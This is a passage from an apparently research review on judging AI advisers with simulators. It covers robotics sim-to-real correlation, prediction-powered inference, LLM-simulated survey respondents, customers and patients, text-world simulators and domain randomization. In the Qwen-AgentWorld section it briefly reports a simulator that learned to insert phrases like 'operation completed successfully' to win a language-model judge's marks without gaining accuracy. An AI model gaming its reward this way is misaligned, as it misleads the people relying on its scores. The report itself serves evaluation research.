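Later tests of SIMPLER were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a policy that did very poorly at putting a toy eggplant into a simulated sink but often succeeded on the real robot. The remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others, so a simulator can predict one policy's real performance accurately but not another's.

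*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two other simulators, using five newer policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers ran nine tabletop tasks while varying the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction's wording or the object handled. The table gives averages over these variations, but SIMPLER's averages exclude unfamiliar objects because it had no test with them.

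| Simulator | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's correlation was 0.92 in one study and 0.40 in another with different policies and tasks. Because a simulator's correlation depends on the policies and tasks used to measure it, it may not hold for the next generation of policies. It also depends on the test conditions. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when the instructions varied, but its Spearman correlation was zero when the appearance of the scene varied.

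Some of this is noise, because each combination of policy, task and variation had only five real runs. With five policies, a random order gives a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

The study also compared the kinds of change that made policies fail. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena new layouts hurt performance most. Researchers could test an outcome simulator in a similar way. If an adviser's worst real failures involve people with little money, the adviser should also do badly with simulated people who have little money.

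Part of the mismatch arose because the policies were unfamiliar with the simulator. After a little extra training in REALM, the average Pearson correlation rose from 0.785 to 0.878 and the MMRV halved to 0.015. Too much extra training can spoil the comparison, because the policies may memorize movements that work in the simulator.

When a simulator suits the task, its results can still agree very closely with real ones. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between simulated results for picking up objects and the results of 752 real picking tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

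Researchers with few policies sometimes pool their results across tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) had only four methods per task, too few for stable rankings, so it computed one correlation over all 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling makes the correlation more stable but can inflate it. If one task is easy in both simulation and reality and another is hard in both, the pooled correlation will be high even if the simulator orders the methods at random within each task. A developer who pooled advice about televisions with advice about changing careers could overestimate a simulator's accuracy for the same reason.

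### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

None of these measures estimates how often a particular policy will succeed in reality. Prediction-powered inference does, by combining many cheap predictions with a few real results that reveal how wrong the predictions are on average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots in a method called SureSim. Its simplest form has two parts:

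μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

There are N cases that are only simulated and n paired cases. The simulated score in case x is f(x), and yᵢ is the real score in paired case i. The first part of the estimate is the average simulated score over the N cases. The second, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average of the real score minus the simulated score in the paired cases. If the simulator is too optimistic, the rectifier is negative and lowers the estimate. Badithela and colleagues prefer a version that averages the simulated scores over all n + N cases instead of only the N.

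Suppose a developer follows 50 people who received an adviser's advice. It turned out well for 52% of them, while the simulator gave 70% for the same 50 people. Another 1,000 simulated cases average 72%. The estimate is

0.72 + (0.52 − 0.70) = 0.54

Averaging over all 1,050 simulated cases gives 0.539, which is nearly the same. Without the paired cases, the developer would have believed 0.72.

The correction is valid only if the paired cases are a random sample from the same population as the rest. If the 50 people all had simple problems, their cases would show the simulator's error only on simple problems. SureSim's experiments met this condition approximately. The researchers collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital copy of each from a photograph. No large collection of real objects with matching digital copies existed, so they took the objects for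 the extra simulations from a digital library and removed those that had no real counterpart.

The SureSim experiments tested a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and a more general policy, π₀, further trained on seven objects. With 60 paired trials, the correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for π₀. SureSim used over 25% fewer real trials for the tomato policy and over 20% fewer for π₀ to reach the same precision as real trials alone.

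More simulation could not increase the saving much. The researchers reused their objects to reach 50,000 simulated cases, but the confidence interval stopped shrinking well before then because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials.

### When simulation does not help

In another test, Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of π₀'s four starting positions. The robot then scored 0.98 out of 1 on average, so its real scores hardly varied, leaving little for the simulator to predict. The correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05. The difference between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, about twice the real scores' variance of 0.014. No version of SureSim did better than real trials alone.

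The general condition follows from the variance of the estimate:

Var(μ̂) ≈ Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

With many simulations the first part almost vanishes. Real trials alone have a variance of Var(y)/n, so simulation helps only if Var(y − f) is smaller than Var(y). If real and simulated outcomes both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, then

Var(y − f) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is less than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the plain estimator is less precise than ignoring the simulator.

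This ρ measures correlation across cases for one adviser, whereas the sim-to-real correlation coefficient measures it across advisers. One can be high while the other is low. For example, a simulator might correctly rank adviser E above adviser A by how many people they help, but be unable to predict which people either of them helps. That simulator would be useless for prediction-powered inference.

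*PPI++* (2023) fixes the loss of precision by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ, which the researcher chooses from the data. Setting λ to 1 gives the plain estimator, and setting it to 0 leaves out the simulator's predictions. With the best λ and many simulations, the variance becomes Var(y)(1 − ρ²)/n, so even a weak correlation ρ between predictions and real outcomes reduces it a little.

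Suppose each real and simulated outcome in the example with 50 paired cases is either good or bad. The table shows how many real cases would give the same precision without a simulator.

| Correlation across cases | Plain estimator | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 76 |

A developer who fully trusts a useless simulator thus wastes almost half of the real data. The last column assumes that the developer knows the best λ. In practice, the developer has to estimate it from the paired cases, and the estimate is uncertain when there are very few of them.

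Averaging several simulations of the same case can also help. A single simulated outcome depends heavily on chance, and any resulting mismatch with the real outcome counts against the simulator. The average over many runs is closer to a probability and varies less. Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulations around each real starting position. When predictions vary less than the real outcomes, the plain estimator can help even at a correlation below 0.5.

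### The same method with simulated survey answers

Social scientists already use this correction with language models that simulate people's answers to survey questions. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treat human answers as the gold standard and the model's answers as observations that may be informative. In econometrics, *Large Language Models* (2024) similarly concludes that simulated subjects can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it.

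Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested how much a correction based on 100 people's answers helps. They used three questions from American surveys, about food eaten in a day, living standards compared with one's parents, and the Supreme Court. Language models simulated the answers using two prompting methods and two fine-tuning methods. Without correction, the estimated averages were wrong by 35% to 86%, depending on the method.

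The plain estimator reduced these errors to between 7% and 19%. But it also reduced the effective sample size, the number of human answers that would give the same precision, by 32% to 43%, so the 100 people counted as only about 57 to 68. With a tuned λ, the errors fell to between 3% and 5%, and the effective sample size rose by 1% to 7% on average. The largest gain was 14%, on the food question. The average λ was 0.15 for food, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the tuned estimator relied mostly on the human answers.

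Correcting the overall average can also increase the error for some groups. On the food question, one fine-tuned model's error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3% after the correction, although it fell for the six other groups tested. A developer who corrects an outcome simulator's average could likewise get worse estimates for some of the people being advised.

The largest test is Wei and Zhu's *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), which predicted 37 opinions and 46 health outcomes from facts such as age, income and occupation. It combined each survey with census data on more than three million people. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers raised the effective sample size by 7% to 12% on average. The best language models raised it by only 2.6% for health and 2.8% for opinions.

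Language models did better than conventional models when there was little training data. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, and a conventional model needed roughly 1,000 training answers to do as well. This is encouraging for simulators that judge advice, since developers will rarely have thousands of recorded outcomes for each kind of advice.

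The gains are small, but an outcome simulator might achieve larger ones. The language models in these studies are well behind the best current models, and Wei and Zhu's models saw only a short list of demographic facts, while an outcome simulator would normally see the person's own account of the problem. On the other hand, a survey answer is much easier to predict than a year of someone's life, and *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) argues that matching people on some tasks is not enough to expect a match on related ones. It recommends correcting each estimate with some human data.

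### Which real outcomes advice would require

Replay error is the only one of these measures that a developer could routinely compute from existing records of advice. The records have to show the person's situation, the advice and what happened later. They can come from human advisers, so the developer doesn't have to expose anyone to a new AI system. But they show only what followed the advice each person received, and an AI adviser may recommend something the human advisers never did.

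The correlation and ranking measures require real outcomes for several advisers, each advising a comparable group of people. A company might already have these if it had randomly assigned users to different versions of an assistant and recorded what happened to them months later. Otherwise it would have to run a new trial, which simulated outcomes could make more precise. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka) proposes using language-model predictions this way, as additional measurements within a randomized experiment.

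Prediction-powered inference requires real outcomes for a random sample of the tested adviser's users. For the other users, the developer needs only descriptions. If the adviser is new, old records can't provide the outcomes, because nobody has followed its advice yet.

A random sample can still give a wrong estimate if some people don't answer the follow-up. Wei and Zhu warn that the method does not correct for this by itself. Suppose that only 35 of the 50 people in the earlier example reply. The advice turned out well for 21 of them, but for only 5 of the 15 who don't reply. The real success rate among all 50 is still 0.52, but the developer sees 21 out of 35, or 0.60. If the simulated average for those 35 is still 0.70, the corrected estimate rises from 0.54 to 0.62.

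## How far do language-model simulators depart from what they simulate?

Each part of the reality gap has a counterpart in advice. The table covers the dynamics, perception and objective gaps, plus actuation, which is how the motors actually respond to a command.

| Gap | In robotics | In advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Real objects slip, bend or jam where simulated ones don't | People and institutions respond differently: a landlord refuses, a bank takes six weeks |
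| Perception | Real sensors give noisier or emptier readings | Real people describe their situation vaguely or leave things out |
| Actuation | Motors lag or fall short of the command | The person follows half of the advice, follows it late or ignores it |
| Objective | The program counts a task as done when it isn't | The simulated person ends up pleased, but the outcome is not good for them |

No one has yet tested an outcome simulator for advice against all four. Researchers have tested language models that simulate text games, software, customers, students and patients, and together these tests address every row of the table. The tests on text games have the most reliable ground truth.

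### Text worlds with fixed rules

A text world is a program that describes a scene in words, accepts a typed action such as opening a drawer, and describes the result. Because its rules are fixed, a researcher can give the same action to a language model and check the model's answer against the program's. In 2024, Wang, Todd and colleagues did this with a set of text games called ByteSized32, prompting language models to predict how each action would change the game's state. Most early studies of this kind checked only one step at a time, and prompted models often had limited accuracy.

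Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, fine-tuned their simulators and also ran them through whole tasks in five text worlds: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (responses from software tools). The "real environment" in this study is the original program, so the results concern the dynamics gap between a language model and software.

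The first test measured next-state accuracy. A model received the true history of a run and the next action, and had to predict the program's next message and whether the task was now complete. Only an exact match counted as correct. Li and colleagues prompted seven general models, first with no examples and then with three. They also fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 40,000 to 160,000 records from each world.

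| Text world | Best prompted model, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% |

The prompted models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were far larger than the fine-tuned models but have since been superseded. They were given up to 50 examples, but adding more stopped helping after 10 to 20. Some of the prompted models' errors were probably differences in wording. GPT-5 matched only 13% of SciWorld's messages with no examples but 49% with three, and three examples are more likely to teach a model SciWorld's phrasing than its science.

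Even so, 79% accuracy is not very high for a simulator that has to run for many steps. If errors were independent, it would get ten steps in a row exactly right about one time in ten. But many errors are harmless, so Li and colleagues also tested whether plans made inside the simulator would work.

This second test reversed the replay check from robotics. An AI agent did a task inside the simulator, and the researchers replayed its actions in the original program. They then calculated a consistency ratio:

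consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the same agent working in the original program

The table gives averages over seven agents, with the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator.

| Text world | Success in the original program | Success according to the simulator | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
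| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

Planning in the simulator cost the agents almost none of their successes in ALFWorld, but a third of them in WebShop. The simulator had to make up the shop's search results, which are too varied to predict accurately. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for an agent running GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. An outcome simulator might benefit in the same way from real rents, waiting times and eligibility rules.

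The ratio compares two overall success rates, so it can be near 1 even when the simulator is wrong about individual tasks. The rates for single agents show errors in both directions. In TextWorld, an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed every task according to the simulator, but only 69% of its plans worked in the original program. In SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 46% of its tasks according to the simulator, while 58% of its plans worked. An outcome simulator would approve bad advice if it made the first kind of error and reject good advice if it made the second.

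GPT-4o-mini also had the lowest ratio in three of the four worlds. The training records came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and Li and colleagues suspect that weaker agents did things those records didn't cover. When they retrained the SciWorld simulator on the same number of records from four different agents, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, although it was not one of the four. This matters for advice because people in trouble don't always act sensibly, and a simulator trained mostly on people who open their post and keep their appointments may be wrong about those who don't.

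The WebShop simulator was useful despite its low ratio. Buying an item there ends the task, so the researchers let agents check a purchase in the simulator first and buy only if it predicted success. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 33.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. More checks didn't always help, as GPT-4-turbo reached 33.3% with up to two checks but only 29.4% with up to ten.

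### Software, websites and search engines

Alibaba's Qwen team built a much larger simulator of this kind, which it describes in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The team trained it on more than ten million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including command lines, phone apps, websites and search engines. To test it, the team took 2,170 steps from real runs by strong AI agents and had each model predict the environment's response. A language model then scored each prediction against the real response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

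The largest Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7 out of 100, barely ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.8. It scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on search, which was still the best search score of any model. Factual accuracy improved the most during training but remained the weakest of the five qualities. So a simulator from 2026, trained on far more data, still can't reliably produce facts that depend on the outside world, which was also the WebShop simulator's main weakness.

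These scores are not percentages of correct predictions, and the scoring rules deliberately forgive some errors. The judge required an exact match only where the earlier steps determine the answer, as when an agent opens a file it has just written. It accepted a plausible answer for facts about the machine that the simulator had no way to determine, such as the exact version of a program. A test of outcome simulators could similarly accept any plausible day for a landlord's call, which the simulator can't predict, but require the correct answer on how much notice the landlord must legally give.

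During training, the team rewarded the simulator for high marks from a language-model judge. The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully", which raised its marks without making it more accurate. The team then added automatic checks for some cases and told the judge which content had to match exactly. A developer who trains an outcome simulator with a similar judge should watch for accounts that end with everyone feeling much better, since the judge may reward such endings even when they are inaccurate.

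An inaccurate simulator can still teach an agent something useful. The Qwen team had its model simulate search engines for entirely fictional worlds and trained an agent to find answers there. The agent's score on a real search benchmark rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained on a live search engine. The made-up facts did no harm because the agent was learning how to search. But the simulator also shaped the agent's habits. The team had told the simulator to withhold full answers from the search results, and the agent opened more and more pages, whereas the agent trained on real search opened fewer. The team also trained another agent on simulated software tools. Its success rate on one real benchmark rose from 32.4% to 36.1% when the simulator had detailed instructions, but fell slightly to 31.5% without them.

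### Simulated customers

Text worlds leave out the person, and the most detailed evidence on how well language models simulate people comes from Zhou and colleagues' comparison of 451 people with 31 user simulators. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests from a customer normally played by a language model. The researchers had people play the customer instead, with the same 165 tasks and the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

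They summarized the results in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four scores concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives per message, how the customer expresses or resolves uncertainty, and how the customer reacts to problems. Each is an average over several measurable habits. For one habit, with rate M in the simulator and H in people, the score is

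100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of the messages from a simulator running GPT-4o. The simulator's score is therefore 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (29.0 + 1.0), or about 7. A simulator that does something twice as often as people scores 67.

The fifth score measures how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent match people's. The sixth compares the agent's success rates. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated the expected calibration error:

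ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here n_b is the number of tasks at difficulty level b, N is the total number of tasks, and p_sim(b) and p_human(b) are the agent's success rates at that level with simulated and human customers. The score is 100 × (1 − ECE).

| Component | People compared with people | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
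| Information per message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

The index weights all six equally, which won't suit every purpose. Much of the difference between 76.0 and 92.7 comes from communication style, which may matter little to someone who only wants to know how often the agent succeeds. The simulators came fairly close to people on success rates. GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.096, compared with 0.081 between groups of people, although its overall index was only 71.2.

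The remaining errors tended to make the agent look better than it was. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to how the simulated customers behave. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulated one tends to give the full name, email address, order number and date in the first message. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and expressed uncertainty twice as often. When something went wrong, people sometimes got angry, while simulated customers more often suggested another way to proceed. This last finding is less certain because the researchers counted words and phrases in all messages, not only those that followed an error.

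This is mostly a perception gap, in the first table's terms, because the agent gets a cleaner description of the problem than a real customer would give. An adviser that never has to ask simulated people for missing facts will look better than it is, and it may never learn to ask if developers train it on such people.

Simulated customers also rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall quality, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. This generosity matters when simulated people give feedback in hindsight.

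Even the benchmark's automatic check for success, which compares the final database with the expected one, often disagreed with people. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and partly successful or unsuccessful in 33% of those that passed. Some of the disagreement may come from known errors in the benchmark. But customers can also accept a solution other than the expected one, or be dissatisfied even when the final database matches it. This is an objective gap in a setting much simpler than most advice.

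Telling a simulator how people behave can correct some of its habits but make others worse. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The experiment was small and tested only one prompt, so it doesn't rule out a better one.

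Newer models may not solve the problem by themselves either. Among OpenAI's models, the index rose slowly, from 71.2 for GPT-4o to 72.4 for GPT-5 and 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but in other families, more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Four simulators fine-tuned to imitate people or play characters scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Better models are now available, but the trend gives little reason to assume that they score close to 92.7.

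### Some customers are harder to simulate than others

An average over all users can hide large errors for some of them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from the same benchmark to compare simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The US participants were speakers of Standard American English and of African American Vernacular English in three age groups. Most groups had about 40 people. GPT-4o was both the agent and the main simulated customer.

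The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, on which the agent had succeeded with simulated customers in 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 out of 5 runs, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. The agent's success rate was close to that average with people who spoke Standard American English, at 50.6%, but only 39.4% with people who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, for whom the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

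The average for the first group was close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The calibration error for that group was still 11.7 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the second group. Across all American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

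Part of this pattern would probably appear even with a perfect simulator. The researchers sorted the tasks by only five runs, and a task that the agent can solve one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so the hardest tasks were bound to look somewhat easier on a second attempt. This effect can't explain the difference between the dialects, because both groups did tasks from the same set.

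Among young adults, the calibration error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria, and 18.9 both in India and for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rates did not differ reliably between countries, so the evidence that it serves some countries worse than others is weak. Still, a developer who checks a simulator only against the group that is easiest to recruit may overestimate its accuracy.

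Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, the customer alone was at fault, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes in carrying out requests and overlook how badly it copes with confused customers.

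The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. With the same agent on all 115 retail tasks, the rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may be better at simulating customers, or their training data may have included the public benchmark. In either case, a developer who switched simulators between two tests could mistake a higher success rate for an improvement in the agent.

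### A more favourable result from tutoring and writing

User simulators do better at predicting which assistant people prefer. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. In about half, the assistant tutored the person in mathematics, and in the rest it helped write a document. Each person then rated the assistant. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the user in the same tasks, and had a separate copy of GPT-4o rate the assistants in those simulated conversations.

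With a simple prompt, the simulated students' messages averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for real students. The researchers then gave each simulated user a profile of one real person, including message length, willingness to ask for clarification and, for writing tasks, content preferences. The simulated students' messages shrank to about 24 words. Across 27 combinations of assistant and task type, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than five dollars for a human one.

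For tutoring, a description of how the person interacts worked better than a full profile. Adding details generally made the simulator follow each instruction about interaction less faithfully. This is consistent with the failure of the persona prompt in the customer-service study, where improving some habits made others worse.

Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the real person's conversation about the same problem or document, so the simulator had information about how that conversation went. Most developers won't have this advantage, because a new user has no such conversation to draw on. The correlations also measure how well the simulator ranks assistants, not how accurate its scores are, so they are compatible with the inflated success rates and ratings in customer service. Still, they suggest that a simulator with many unrealistic habits can help sort good assistants from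 bad ones.

### Medical advice with real and simulated patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared real people seeking medical advice with simulated ones. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to one of four groups. Three groups each got help from a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

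When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than theirs.

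The transcripts show a medical version of the perception gap, in which the models mentioned relevant conditions less often when they relied on what participants told them. They mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of these conversations, compared with about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those.

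An even larger loss occurred between the models' suggestions and the participants' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better at picking the right suggestions than someone choosing at random. This is close to the actuation gap, since people often received the right advice but didn't use it. The models' advice was also at fault. Two participants who described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage got different advice, one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

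Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results varied less. Across the scenarios and models, the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. A developer who had relied on the simulated patients would have overestimated the medical assistants and learned little about where they fail. Multiple-choice questions from medical exams were no better a guide. On some topics, the models scored over 80% on these questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using the models answered the matching scenario correctly.

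This test covers simulated patients, not simulated outcomes. The participants only imagined being ill, and the researchers compared their choices with doctors' opinions, not with what later happened to a patient. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or take the advice more seriously. But an outcome simulator also has to predict what the person tells the adviser and what the person does next, and its account of the consequences is useful only if it gets both right.

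All three models in the trial are now obsolete. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the most capable reasoning models rival or exceed physicians on demanding diagnostic tasks, and lack of knowledge is not what makes them unready for unsupervised use with patients. The comparison with physicians used written cases that clinicians had selected and tidied up, so it doesn't show whether the public would get better help from newer models. The old models left clear room for improvement in choosing the right action, which they did only 56.3% of the time even with the full scenario. They could already name a relevant condition in 95% of cases, and the failure there came from what people left out and what they ignored. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly, but a test with simulated patients can show whether they do only if those patients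 omit symptoms and disregard advice about as often as real people do.

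## Does varying the simulated world make judgements of advice more reliable?

If simulated people explain their problems clearly and do whatever the adviser suggests, risky advice will look better than it is. Roboticists have a similar problem with friction, lighting and motor delays, which they can't measure exactly. One solution is domain randomization, in which they vary these settings in simulation instead of searching for the correct ones. The developer of an outcome simulator could likewise vary how reliably simulated people follow advice, how much money they have or how quickly a landlord replies.

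No one has yet tested this on an outcome simulator for advice. The evidence comes from robots, AI agents that use software tools, text worlds and simulated customers.

### Training in many worlds at once

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which parameters of the simulator to vary, such as friction.
2. Choose a range for each parameter.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter from its range and run the policy in that version of the simulator.
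4. Adjust the policy to raise its average reward over all the versions.

In symbols, the aim is to find

π_DR = argmax_π E_ξ [ J_ξ(π) ]

Here ξ stands for the values drawn in one episode, J_ξ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in that version of the simulator, and E_ξ is the average over all versions. A policy can have the best average and still do badly in some versions. To test a finished policy, a developer can follow the first three steps and record the policy's score in each version.

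Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the technique to teach a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. They trained it only on deliberately unrealistic simulated images, in which every surface had random colours or patterns, and the lights, camera position and other objects on the table varied. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones. A robot using its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials.

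Some variations mattered much more than others. Leaving the other objects out of the training images raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference.

A network can learn to ignore a block's colour because the colour has no bearing on where the block is. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explicitly assumes that the varied property is independent of the relevant ones and of the right answer. Roboticists also vary physical properties such as mass and friction. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) calls this dynamics randomization, as opposed to visual randomization. A policy can't ignore friction, because the best push depends on it. It has to either work out the friction from how the block moves or choose a push that is acceptable at any friction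 in the range.

Advice involves both kinds of property. Spelling mistakes are usually like colour, since they don't change which plan is best. Whether the person will carry out the plan is like friction.

### A robot hand and automatic ranges

Choosing ranges by hand is slow, and the ranges can go out of date. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI automated the choice. Training starts with a single version of the simulator, calibrated to the real robot. The program repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random and tests the policy. It moves that edge outwards if the average result is good enough, and back if the result is too poor. The ranges grow as the policy improves.

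The researchers compared policies on a simpler task than the cube, in which the hand had to turn a block to up to 50 target positions in a row. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand.

| Ranges used in training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, widest, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

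The first two policies differed only in their ranges. The policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation but much worse on the real hand. The researchers had tuned those ranges for an earlier version of the hardware and simulator and had not updated them. The last policy also had far more training, so its wider ranges explain only part of its advantage.

With automatic ranges, the hand solved a Rubik's cube in 60% of trials when the solution needed 15 face rotations, and in 20% when it needed 26. The networks that tracked the cube through cameras also depended on randomization. Without it, their average error in judging the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With it, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

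The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt to the particular hand and cube. In simulated trials, its time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds over the first several flips, to about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, the time jumped again.

A developer could use the same method for advice by starting with cooperative simulated people and making them less reliable as long as the adviser coped. But the ranges would then depend on what the adviser can handle, and the method wouldn't ensure that they matched real people. Other methods search for the settings that are hardest for the current policy. According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), the most advanced ones use real-world data to guide the choice of settings.

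### A walking robot that did not need it

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, found that randomization can be unnecessary, insufficient or even harmful. They worked with Laikago, a four-legged robot to which an earlier team had been unable to transfer policies directly from simulation. The policies that Xie's team trained without any randomization walked on the real robot, and handled slopes, pushes and extra weight that were not part of their training.

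The researchers suspected that the earlier failures came from other design choices, so they reproduced two of those choices. They removed the policy's estimate of the robot's speed, and the robot often fell sideways. They also made the motors hold their target positions much more stiffly, and the robot stumbled when a foot touched the ground at an unexpected time. In both cases, the policies failed on the real robot even after training with randomization. Similarly, training an adviser on more varied people may not help much if it never finds out whether the person acted on its last suggestion.

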